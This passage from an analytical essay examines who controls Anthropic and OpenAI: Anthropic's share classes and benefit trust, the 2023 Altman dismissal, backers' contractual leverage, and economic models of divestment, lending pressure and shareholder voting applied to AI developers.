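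A similar suit over safety could succeed only if the share price fell, however dangerous the model was. If a company concealed a dangerous flaw and its stock dropped when the flaw became public, shareholders could claim for their own losses but not for the harm the flaw did to other people.

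## Who can overrule investors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Founders can outvote the other shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, but shareholders there still elect every director. Shareholders have less say at Anthropic, where an independent trust elects most of the board, and at OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation appoints all of it. Both companies present this as a way to stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety. It also limits the influence of investors who want the companies to be more cautious.

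### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover of the S-1 it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
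|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic backers, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

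A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would gain votes that Amazon never had.

The founders' company has seven members, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a translated summary of the final prospectus. The share's number of votes rises whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock, so the founders keep their 50.1% however many shares the company sells.

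The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of all votes after the listing, which brings the seven to about 61% if they vote together. The buyers of the 1,127 million shares that Anthropic (2026) reported selling in the offering together received about 7% or 8% of the votes.

### A shareholder proposal at Anthropic

A pension fund that first bought Anthropic stock at the listing could file a shareholder proposal in November 2027 at the earliest, provided the SEC has not by then abolished the federal rule that allows such proposals. The proposal could ask Anthropic to report on how it tests whether its models could escape human control. Amazon and Google could not file one with their non-voting stock.

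The founders' majority extends to shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. If the founders' company votes against a proposal, it can win at most 49.9% of the vote. If the founders also vote their own shares against it, the maximum falls to about 39%. Anthropic's outside shareholders are therefore in almost the same position as Meta's. They would need to cast about 13% of their votes for a proposal to reach the 5% that lets a filer resubmit it, and about 65% to reach the highest resubmission threshold of 25%.

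Outside shareholders might still win if the founders disagreed. Libnanews reports that when the founders' company has no majority, the Class F share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided enough holders take part. Suppose one founder has left and the other six divide three against three over the pension fund's proposal. If 60% of Class A votes favor it, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40 and the proposal would pass, though probably only as advice to the board.

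### Removing a director

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, just before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had the right to elect the other four members. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant.

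Since the listing, shareholders have had a vote on the seats that do not belong to the trust, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes. Public investors would need the founders' agreement to remove Daniela Amodei and the trust's agreement to remove Liddell. Selling to a hostile bidder would not get around this, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would still be outvoted. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure hinders unwanted mergers and takeover bids, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

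The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions, but the cover of the S-1 lists only its power to elect and remove directors, so the trust could probably block a decision only through them.

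A vacant seat can end the trust's majority on Anthropic's board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. By October they held three of the six occupied seats. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three about releasing a model.

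Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job but exempts "controlled" companies. Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board, a power meant to check the company's managers.

### Changing the trust's powers

thezvi reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's control of the board lasts only as long as the people it oversees accept it.

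When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. The company's charter contained no such mechanism in October 2026. According to loops, the charter allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. He inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

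*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed that agreement with its S-1. The same filing created the employees' Class E shares. This fits thezvi's reading, since there would be little reason to give employees special votes unless they had something important to decide. He adds that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. But the S-1's cover says only that Class E votes on limited matters, and neither Reuters' nor NDTV Profit's account mentions a power over the trust. His reading is plausible, but it needs confirmation from the agreement itself.

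The trust's strength depends on the size of the required majority. If an override needed two-thirds of the employees' votes, for example, staff who worried about safety could stop the founders from overriding the trust. If the founders needed only a few employees on their side, the trust would be much weaker than its control of the board suggests. Public investors would have no say in this kind of override, whereas the 2023 version relied on shareholders in general.

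### Who the trustees are, and what happens when founders leave

The trust has room for five trustees and had four by late October 2026. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists them as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, an astrophysicist. They hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Bernanke joined, and they choose new trustees themselves. They advise managers on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

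Trustees with no shares have no personal reason to favor a profitable launch over a safe one, but they may lack the knowledge to challenge Anthropic's researchers. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the membership supports this view. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although the S-1 lists it first among the kinds of expertise that trustees should have.

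The trust would matter more if most of the founders left. Libnanews reports that once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The founders would therefore keep their majority for about 18 months after their number fell below three. As long as at least three remained eligible, they would keep the full 50.1%, so if only three were left, two of them could direct it.

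Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will decide ordinary votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. But the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, a structure companies used to adopt to fend off hostile takeovers, so investors will be able to replace only some of those directors each year. According to thezvi, the trust will still elect the majority of the board, and the employees' special votes will expire with the founders' share. Public investors would gain power over shareholder proposals but still could not replace the board.

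### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit governed OpenAI's commercial subsidiary, and investors in the subsidiary had no vote on the nonprofit's directors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

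Investors could not vote the directors out, so Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and venture capital firms including Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Reuters reported that some investors were also looking into a lawsuit, but their chances were poor because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI had told investors in writing to think of their money almost as a donation.

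Investors could also withhold money. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Semafor reported that Microsoft had delivered only a fraction of its investment and that much of the total was cloud computing. Microsoft publicly stood by its commitments, but the directors knew that OpenAI could not train or run its models without Microsoft's computers.

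These appeals failed over the weekend. The directors looked for other ways to keep the company going. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei turned down a proposal to merge Anthropic with OpenAI that month. On Sunday night the board appointed a new interim chief executive instead of reinstating Altman.

Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Greg Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. Within hours, OpenAI employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. By Wednesday 22 November, Altman had an agreement to return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

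The order of events suggests that the staff's threat influenced the directors more than the investors' appeals did. The directors had resisted investors for two days but gave way soon after the staff's letter. Although they could appoint another chief executive, they could not replace nearly everyone who knew how to build the models.

Investors had made the OpenAI employees' threat to leave far more credible. Microsoft offered to hire them all and give them computers to work on, and it already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to find jobs separately, and many might have stayed. The planned share sale also gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. The staff probably decided the outcome, but they might not have succeeded without Microsoft.

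It is less clear that investors overturned a safety decision. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On her account, the directors could not oversee safety properly because they could not rely on what he told them.

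Anthropic's trust could run into the same difficulty. The directors it elects might dismiss Dario Amodei over a dangerous model, and his staff might then threaten to leave with him. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. Those shares carry votes but have no cash value, so losing them would hardly stop anyone who had decided to leave.

### OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

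In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the stock, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft took about 27%. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. This power does not depend on the size of its stake, so new investors can reduce its share of the profits without gaining a say over the board.

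Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, which both back Anthropic, agreed in early 2026 to invest in OpenAI too.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so they could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court. They let it proceed on conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

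On paper, these rules protect safety decisions from investors more strongly than Anthropic's do. Anthropic's directors have to balance safety against shareholders' returns, so they could defend a risky launch by pointing to the profits, an argument OpenAI's directors cannot lawfully use. Public officials can also enforce OpenAI's conditions, so the company's insiders cannot drop them just by agreeing among themselves.

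The main weakness in the foundation's control of OpenAI is that the foundation and the company have largely the same directors. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's, including Altman. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, counting Kolter, who were not also company directors. Even then, most of the people who can remove the company's directors would be company directors themselves.

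OpenAI's shareholders have few ways to challenge any of this. They cannot use Rule 14a-8 while the company is private, and *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027. OpenAI is probably in no hurry, because private investors are still willing to fund it and waiting lets it avoid publishing the detailed account of its finances and risks that Anthropic had to give. Under the present rules, the foundation would still choose every director after a listing.

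### What strategic backers want, and what they could withhold

Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and Microsoft cannot appoint a director at OpenAI, but all three can exert pressure through their contracts. They want developers to buy their computing power and to supply good models they can sell to their own cloud customers. In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products that runs until 2032. In April 2026 the two companies made the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through other clouds.

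Anthropic's funding contracts can discourage caution. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets and that some of Amazon's money depends on how much computing capacity has been delivered. If tests found a serious flaw in a new Claude model and Anthropic delayed it for six months, the lost sales could make it miss a target and lose money from Google. The targets are blacked out in the filing, so outsiders cannot tell how long Anthropic could delay a model without missing one.

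Anthropic also depends on the chip company Broadcom for credit. Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes (promises to pay later). The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add about $400 million in interest in the first year. This gives Anthropic another reason to keep its revenue growing.

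Computing power would probably be the hardest thing to replace if a backer withheld it. A developer that lost access to a large data centre might wait years for another, whereas Anthropic could manage for some time without Google's $30 billion because it had more than four times that in cash and short-term investments. Losing a cloud marketplace would hurt sales quickly, but customers could still buy directly from the developer.

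Developers reduce the risk of a backer cutting off their computing by using several suppliers. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it could shift some work if one of them made unwelcome demands. A backer that cut off a developer's computing would also make its own stake worth much less. Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic was worth something like $200 billion at the listing price. (Rijo reports that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%, so the cap presumably uses a different measure from the prospectus.) Microsoft's influence in November 2023 came mainly from what it offered OpenAI's staff, and it did not have to cut anything off.

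A backer could use the same power to demand more safety testing, but in the best-known example, the backer did not wait for a safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval, and Microsoft later confirmed it.

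### Pressing a developer through its backers' shareholders

Shareholders who have no votes at Anthropic or OpenAI could try to influence them through Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet. A Microsoft shareholder might ask the company to report each year on the safety tests it requires before selling another developer's model. Microsoft has disabled services to an Israeli military unit on ethical grounds, so it could presumably also refuse to sell a model that had not passed certain tests.

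Microsoft is the most promising of the three because it has no controlling founders, unlike Alphabet, and has promised to keep its filing thresholds through 2027. It also owns part of OpenAI and took part in the private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing.

A shareholder request for a report on testing standards would be more likely to reach a vote than one that required a particular test for a particular model. But shareholders would be asking Microsoft to make a request of OpenAI, and either company could refuse.

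Shareholders of all three companies also share the backers' interest in selling more computing. They might support safety tests that protect their company's reputation, but they have less reason to support a delay that would leave its data centres idle.

### Who benefits from keeping investors out

Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that safety sometimes costs money. It warned investors that its decisions may conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If an ordinary company said this and then delayed its best product, an activist fund might demand new directors. At Anthropic, the fund could buy billions of dollars of stock and still be unable to win a board seat against the founders' wishes.

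That protection would be useful if investors care more about growth than safety, as the market's reaction to Bard and the low votes for AI oversight suggest. Investors today seem more likely to revolt over a delayed model than over one launched too soon.

But managers can put speed first without pressure from shareholders, and keeping investors off Anthropic's board does not reduce competition from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic was still private when it dropped its pledge to pause development, and Semafor cited competitors in its account of the decision. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in its S-1 that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves, and that it will not slow down on its own.

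The founders also have a financial interest, since each holds Class A stock and options worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive, although a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price. The trustees hold no shares. If thezvi is right that founders and employees can overrule the trustees, others can remove the least financially interested group from power.

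A pension fund that feared an AI disaster could not remove a reckless director of Anthropic or OpenAI, even if every other outside shareholder agreed. As at Alphabet, this would matter most after a serious accident, when investors might turn against managers who still had the support of the founders or the foundation.

Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. At a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own $2 million of stock, or 2% of the shares if that is less, so a small pension fund could sue Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's shareholders would need the full 2% while it remains private, which would cost billions of dollars. Winning would be hard at either company, because judges generally accept the balance directors strike if they are informed and have no personal interest in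 the decision.

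## Economic models of selling and voting, applied to AI companies

An investor who cannot vote out a director of Anthropic or OpenAI can still refuse to own the company. Divestment campaigners hope that if enough investors refuse, a company will have to pay more to raise money, which will slow it down. Economic models mostly predict that divestment has a tiny effect on a listed company unless a large majority of investors join in, because other investors buy the shares.

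### How selling could change a company

When a fund sells its shares, the company loses no cash. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two ways the sale might still affect the company, one of which is that the new owners might press managers harder than the old ones did. This is unlikely if the old owners sold because they cared more about the company's conduct than the new ones do.

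Divestment can also affect a company through its share price. Sellers have to accept a lower price to attract buyers, and a buyer who pays less for the same expected profits earns a higher return. That return is the company's cost of capital, which a project must beat to be worth funding. Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on a data centre that should bring in $11 billion one year later, a return of 10%. If divestment raised the cost of capital from 9% to 11%, the project would no longer be worth funding.

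If managers expected the data centre to return 30%, the same divestment would not change their decision to build it. AI developers often expect very large profits from a better model and fear falling behind without one, so they may keep investing despite a rise in the cost of capital that would stop a company from building an ordinary factory.

### Why other buyers undo most of it

When investors sell a company's shares because they object to it, the price has to fall only until the stock is slightly cheaper than others of similar risk, because investors who don't share the objection will then buy it. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, cite a Financial Times report that hedge funds were buying the oil shares that socially responsible investors had sold.

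A small effect remains because the buyers end up with more of the shunned companies than a balanced portfolio would include, and they want compensation for the extra risk. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) model this formally in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*. Green investors refuse to hold polluters, while neutral investors care only about risk and return. A polluter can pay a fixed cost to reform, after which green investors will hold its stock. As more investors turn green, fewer neutral investors are left to bear the polluters' risk, so the polluters' share price falls. A polluter reforms once the gain from a higher share price exceeds the cost of reforming.

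Heinkel and colleagues found that, with inputs they considered realistic, more than 20% of investors had to be green before any polluter reformed. At the time, green investors controlled at most 10% of funds.

That threshold depends heavily on how easily one stock can replace another. *The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment* (Schirnhofer, 2010), a thesis that Zechner supervised, restates the model's equations and inputs. The threshold is 25% when reform costs about 5% of a clean company's share price and the correlation between clean and polluting companies' cash flows is 0.5, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. It rises to about 86% with a correlation of 0.93, which Berk and van Binsbergen measured between American stocks that passed a social screen and those that failed it. Neutral investors then lose little by buying more shares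 in polluters, since the two groups of stocks carry nearly the same risks.

### A formula for the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen's model covers a single period. All investors weigh expected return against risk in the same way, but some of them refuse to hold "dirty" stocks. Divestment then widens the gap between the cost of capital of dirty and clean companies by approximately:

**MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

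| Symbol | Meaning | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| MRP | Market risk premium: the extra yearly return investors demand for holding stocks instead of a safe asset | 6% |
| V | Dirty stocks' share of the whole market's value | 27% |
| γ | Share of investors' wealth that refuses dirty stocks | 2% |
| ρ | Correlation between the returns of dirty and clean stocks | 0.93 |

The term γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of the money that has left to the money that remains to absorb the shares. The term (1 − ρ²) is the part of the dirty stocks' risk that clean stocks don't share, which is about 14% here.

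With these values, Berk and van Binsbergen get an increase of 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), so a company would pay about $44,000 more a year on each $1 billion of capital. Industry groups that promote this kind of investing have put γ as high as 33%, which gives an increase of only 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that more than 80% of the market would have to take part for the effect to be significant.

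### The formula applied to an AI developer

The short formula assumes that dirty stocks are about as volatile as the market. This is doubtful for an AI developer, so the calculation below restores the full formula's ratio of the variance of the dirty stocks' returns to the variance of the market's. Variance is the square of volatility, so if a stock is twice as volatile as the market, the result is four times as large.

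The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's value at the offering price at about $1.1 trillion, which would be 2% of a $55 trillion stock market. If a single developer of that size has a correlation of 0.6 with other stocks and twice the market's volatility, the formula gives 6% × 2% × 0.64 × 4, or about 31 basis points, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). The correlation and volatility figures are guesses, since Anthropic has traded too briefly for anyone to measure them well.

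The table also shows what might happen if investors shunned all five listed developers at once. It assumes that the five make up 20% of the market, have a correlation of 0.85 with the rest, and have 1.5 times the market's variance.

| Share of investors' wealth that divests | Rise for one developer | Rise for all five listed developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 basis points | 1.0 basis points |
| 10% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
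| 33% | 15 | 25 |
| 50% | 31 | 50 |
| Needed for a rise of one percentage point | 77% | 67% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the approximation becomes less accurate when so many investors leave. Better data on Anthropic's shares would probably not make the campaign succeed. Even if the shares moved quite independently of other stocks, a one-point rise would require investors holding 68% of all investors' wealth to leave.

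If investors demanded a return of 11% a year instead of 10% from a company whose profits they expected to grow by 5% a year forever, its share price would fall by a sixth. At that lower price, the shares that raised $81.3 billion for Anthropic would have raised about $68 billion. Divestment by 2% of investors would have reduced the amount raised by only about $100 million.

### Anthropic's search for money

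Berk and van Binsbergen expect a refusal to fund profitable projects to change little, because plenty of other investors will step in. Frontier AI developers might seem unusually exposed to such refusals because they need so much new money. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion are more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Even so, its share offering in November 2026 fits the prediction.

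Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold about 980 million at $83, not counting any extra shares for its banks, and raised roughly $20 billion more than the midpoint of its original plan. Investors reportedly ordered seven times the shares on sale. Buyers often inflate their orders for a popular offering because they expect to receive only part of what they ask for, so true demand was probably lower. Still, Anthropic could have lost many buyers without having to cancel the sale. It also set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), whom a campaign aimed at pension funds would hardly have reached.

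Another $26 billion came from a private sale of stock to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The models leave out investors like these. An ordinary buyer wants a discount for taking on extra risk. A chip company that funds Anthropic also gains a customer with more money to spend on chips, so it might pay full price, or even a little more, for shares that other investors had refused.

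Anthropic also raises money well before it needs it. According to thezvi, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its September balance plus the November proceeds comes to about $239 billion, before fees and later spending. Only $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months.

Investors would have more power if revenue stopped growing fast enough to cover the later payments. Anthropic could not save much by training smaller models, because it owes most of the money whether or not it uses the computers. If investors refused to provide more money at that point, they could threaten the company's survival, and managers might rush out a product to bring in cash.

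### Index funds as buyers

When a company joins an index, the funds that track the index have to buy its stock, and they sell a little of everything else to pay for it. If Anthropic made up 3% of an index, a $100 billion fund tracking that index would have to buy $3 billion of Anthropic's shares, whatever the price.

Many indexes count only the shares that the public can trade, so index funds buy more as earlier investors become free to sell. Most of Anthropic's earlier holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders and largest holders up to a year, although some can sell sooner. The Tech Portal puts these early-release shares at about 3.6 billion, worth around $300 billion at the offering price. A divesting church or pension fund would be a small seller by comparison.

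Index funds could also make a divestment campaign more effective. They hold a fixed proportion of each company, so they don't buy extra shares when divestment lowers the price, and other investors have to buy everything the divestors sell. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, raising a single developer's cost of capital by one percentage point requires investors with 77% of wealth to divest. If index funds own 40% of the market, that share falls to 46%. But that 46% would have to come from the 60% outside the index funds, so campaigners would still have to persuade about three-quarters of the investors who were free to sell.

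Campaigners could instead put pressure on index publishers. From 2017 until 2023, S&P Dow Jones Indices refused to add companies with multiple share classes to its main American indexes. A similar rule on AI safety would move a lot of money at once, but the publisher would have to decide which developers were safe, and its customers might not want to miss the gains from those it excluded.

### Lenders to data centres

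Refusing to lend to a company may work better than selling its shares. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found divestment had little or no lasting effect on the prices of listed stocks, but that withdrawing other kinds of investment could affect a company's value and cost of capital. The review dates from 2020, before the boom in AI data centres, so it supports this claim only indirectly.

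A large loan may depend on a few banks or credit funds, which negotiate its terms directly with the borrower. These lenders could, for example, require a data centre's tenant to let outsiders test its models for hacking ability, and charge the borrower a higher rate if the tenant refused. On an $8 billion loan, one extra percentage point would cost $80 million a year. Shareholders have no such contract with the company and would have to persuade most of the market to raise its financing costs by the same amount.

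Anthropic has some exposure to this kind of pressure. thezvi reports that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below the investment grade that many cautious funds require, so fewer investors can replace a lender who drops out. Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies. Such companies often borrow to build, using a customer's promise of future payments to reassure the lender. Banks that refused to lend to them could delay computing power that Anthropic was counting on.

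Lenders care mainly about being repaid. A bank whose borrower relies on rent from Anthropic has reason to worry about a six-month delay to a model, because it would reduce the revenue that pays the rent. The bank also has reason to fear an accident that would ruin Anthropic, so it might accept cheap precautions. Stricter lending would also have little effect on Alphabet or Microsoft, which can pay for much of their construction from profits, and it might help them pull ahead of developers that rent.

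### Rewarding the more careful developers

An investor who refuses to hold any AI developer gives none of them a reason to improve, because a developer that adopts better safety tests is still excluded. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) compares this blanket exclusion with "tilting", which means avoiding most of a harmful industry but investing in its best-behaved companies.

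Edmans and colleagues model a single company whose manager can take a corrective action that reduces the harm to others but also reduces the company's value. The company also raises money to expand, which increases both its value and the harm it does. Exclusion is better at limiting the expansion, while tilting is better at getting the manager to act. They conclude that tilting suits industries in which the corrective action removes much of the harm, such as fossil fuels, and that exclusion may suit controversial weapons, which are hard to make less harmful.

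People who worry about AI disagree about how much of the danger outside testing and better containment would remove. If they would remove most of it, a fund could tilt its holdings by buying only developers that adopted them. If nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable model, these measures would remove little of the danger, and the fund's money would help pay for larger training runs. A tilting fund might well choose Anthropic, which presents itself as a responsible developer. The fund would then be supporting the expansion of a company that says it will not slow down on its own.

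The strategy is also harder to carry out if investors can't see whether the company has reformed. A fund that relies on an imperfect safety rating has to promise larger purchases to make reform worthwhile, because a company that reforms might still get a poor rating. Larger purchases also mean more expansion. If the fund does its own research and buys a poorly rated company that has in fact reformed, the public may accuse it of greenwashing.

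In a revised version of the model where the investor cannot commit to future trades, stronger social concern can backfire. A very concerned investor will refuse to buy even after signs of reform, and a manager who expects this has no reason to reform. A fund that considered all frontier AI development reckless would face the same difficulty. Managers would not believe its promise to buy, though they might believe the same promise from a fund with more moderate concerns.

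Greater disclosure can also backfire in this version, because the share price then reflects the reform's cost more fully. This is a problem for AI campaigners, whose shareholder proposals mostly ask for reports. An earlier version from 2023 is more favorable to tilting. Edmans and colleagues found there that traders who buy underpriced shares make tilting more effective relative to exclusion, and AI stocks have plenty of eager buyers.

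### When dearer money makes a company less careful

Even a divestment campaign large enough to raise a company's cost of capital could lead it to do more harm. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that when capital became more expensive, high-emission companies emitted more greenhouse gas per unit of output, while low-emission companies hardly changed.

Cleaner production usually costs money now and pays off later, while cutting corners brings in cash quickly. A higher cost of capital makes later money worth less today. Suppose a developer can release a model quickly and earn $10 billion in one year, or test it thoroughly and earn $11 billion in two years. At a cost of capital of 8%, the careful release is worth $9.4 billion today and the quick one $9.3 billion. At 12%, the careful release is worth $8.8 billion and the quick one $8.9 billion, so the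 developer would choose the quick release.

The evidence concerns emissions, which may be a poor guide to AI. Training a larger model also means spending heavily now for revenue later, so a higher cost of capital would discourage both training and testing. A developer might build fewer dangerous models but take less care with each. Hartzmark and Shue do not claim that divestment does more harm than good overall, since other effects may outweigh the one they found. And if divestment barely moves the cost of capital, it won't make developers noticeably more reckless.

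The harm also depends on whether customers can switch. Evidence Investor, in an account of the research, points out that software cannot replace cement, so raising the cost of capital for cement companies barely reduces how much cement the world produces. A business that uses Claude, by contrast, can often move to a model from OpenAI or Google. Investors who raised the cost of capital only for the least careful developer might therefore shift its customers to safer rivals. Raising it equally for all developers would not have this effect.

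Divestors might also help investors who want to buy a company and reform it. In the model in *Are Socially Responsible Funds Viable?* (Dasgupta, Jenter and colleagues, 2026), funds that refuse to own dirty companies make it profitable for other funds to buy those companies and clean them up. This strategy would be difficult at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, where a fund could buy shares cheaply and still lack the votes to change anything.

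### When voting works better than selling

Berk and van Binsbergen advise concerned investors to buy shares and vote them instead of selling. Broccardo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model where each company can pay a cost d to avoid harm h to the rest of the world. Some investors in the model give other people's welfare a weight λ, between 0 and 1, in their decisions.

Suppose a safety measure would cost an AI developer $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of expected harm. A shareholder who owns one-millionth of the company would lose $1,000. If she weights other people's welfare at 1%, the $2 billion net benefit counts for $20 million in her decision, so she votes for the measure. When most shareholders care even slightly about others, a vote therefore produces the best result for society.

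Selling doesn't have this property. The same shareholder would lose some diversification by selling, and other buyers would offset much of the effect on the price. In the model, only investors with λ above a cutoff sell. If even the most concerned investors are unwilling to pay most of the clean-up cost themselves, nobody sells and no company reforms. Selling can also push a company into a reform that costs more than the harm it prevents.

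The result reverses if most shareholders are purely selfish. They would vote down every costly reform, so selling would be more effective than voting, though neither would usually achieve the best outcome. But the model doesn't account for selfish shareholders who might vote for safety because an AI disaster could damage their other investments.

The economic model assumes that the result of a vote binds the company and that shareholders vote according to their own preferences. In practice, most shareholder proposals on AI are advisory, founders can defeat them at most of the listed developers, and fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers. The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is, but shareholders who care equally about other people may disagree completely about the danger from a new AI model.

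Microsoft comes closest to meeting the model's conditions, but its shareholders rejected the 2025 AI proposals. Some who voted against them may have cared about the harm but doubted that a report would reduce it.

If Microsoft adopted a costly safety measure and its customers moved to a less careful rival, the measure would prevent less harm than shareholders had expected. Broccardo and colleagues find that voting still works when shareholders make decisions for all their companies at once. Index-fund managers hold shares in every listed developer, so they could support the same safety rule at each of them. However, Microsoft is the only one where founders could not block the rule.

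## Measured effects of divestment and engagement, from South Africa to fossil fuels

Economic models predict that divestment barely changes a company's cost of capital. Researchers who studied past divestment campaigns mostly found the same, but coal companies borrowed much less after banks decided to stop lending to them. Investors who kept their shares and pressed for change have won concessions, including three seats on Exxon's board, although Exxon later produced more oil.

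### The South African boycott

Campaigners against apartheid asked American institutions to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) reports that Protestant and Catholic churches pledged in 1980 to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to the country. Harvard and Columbia sold shares in 1986 and 1987.

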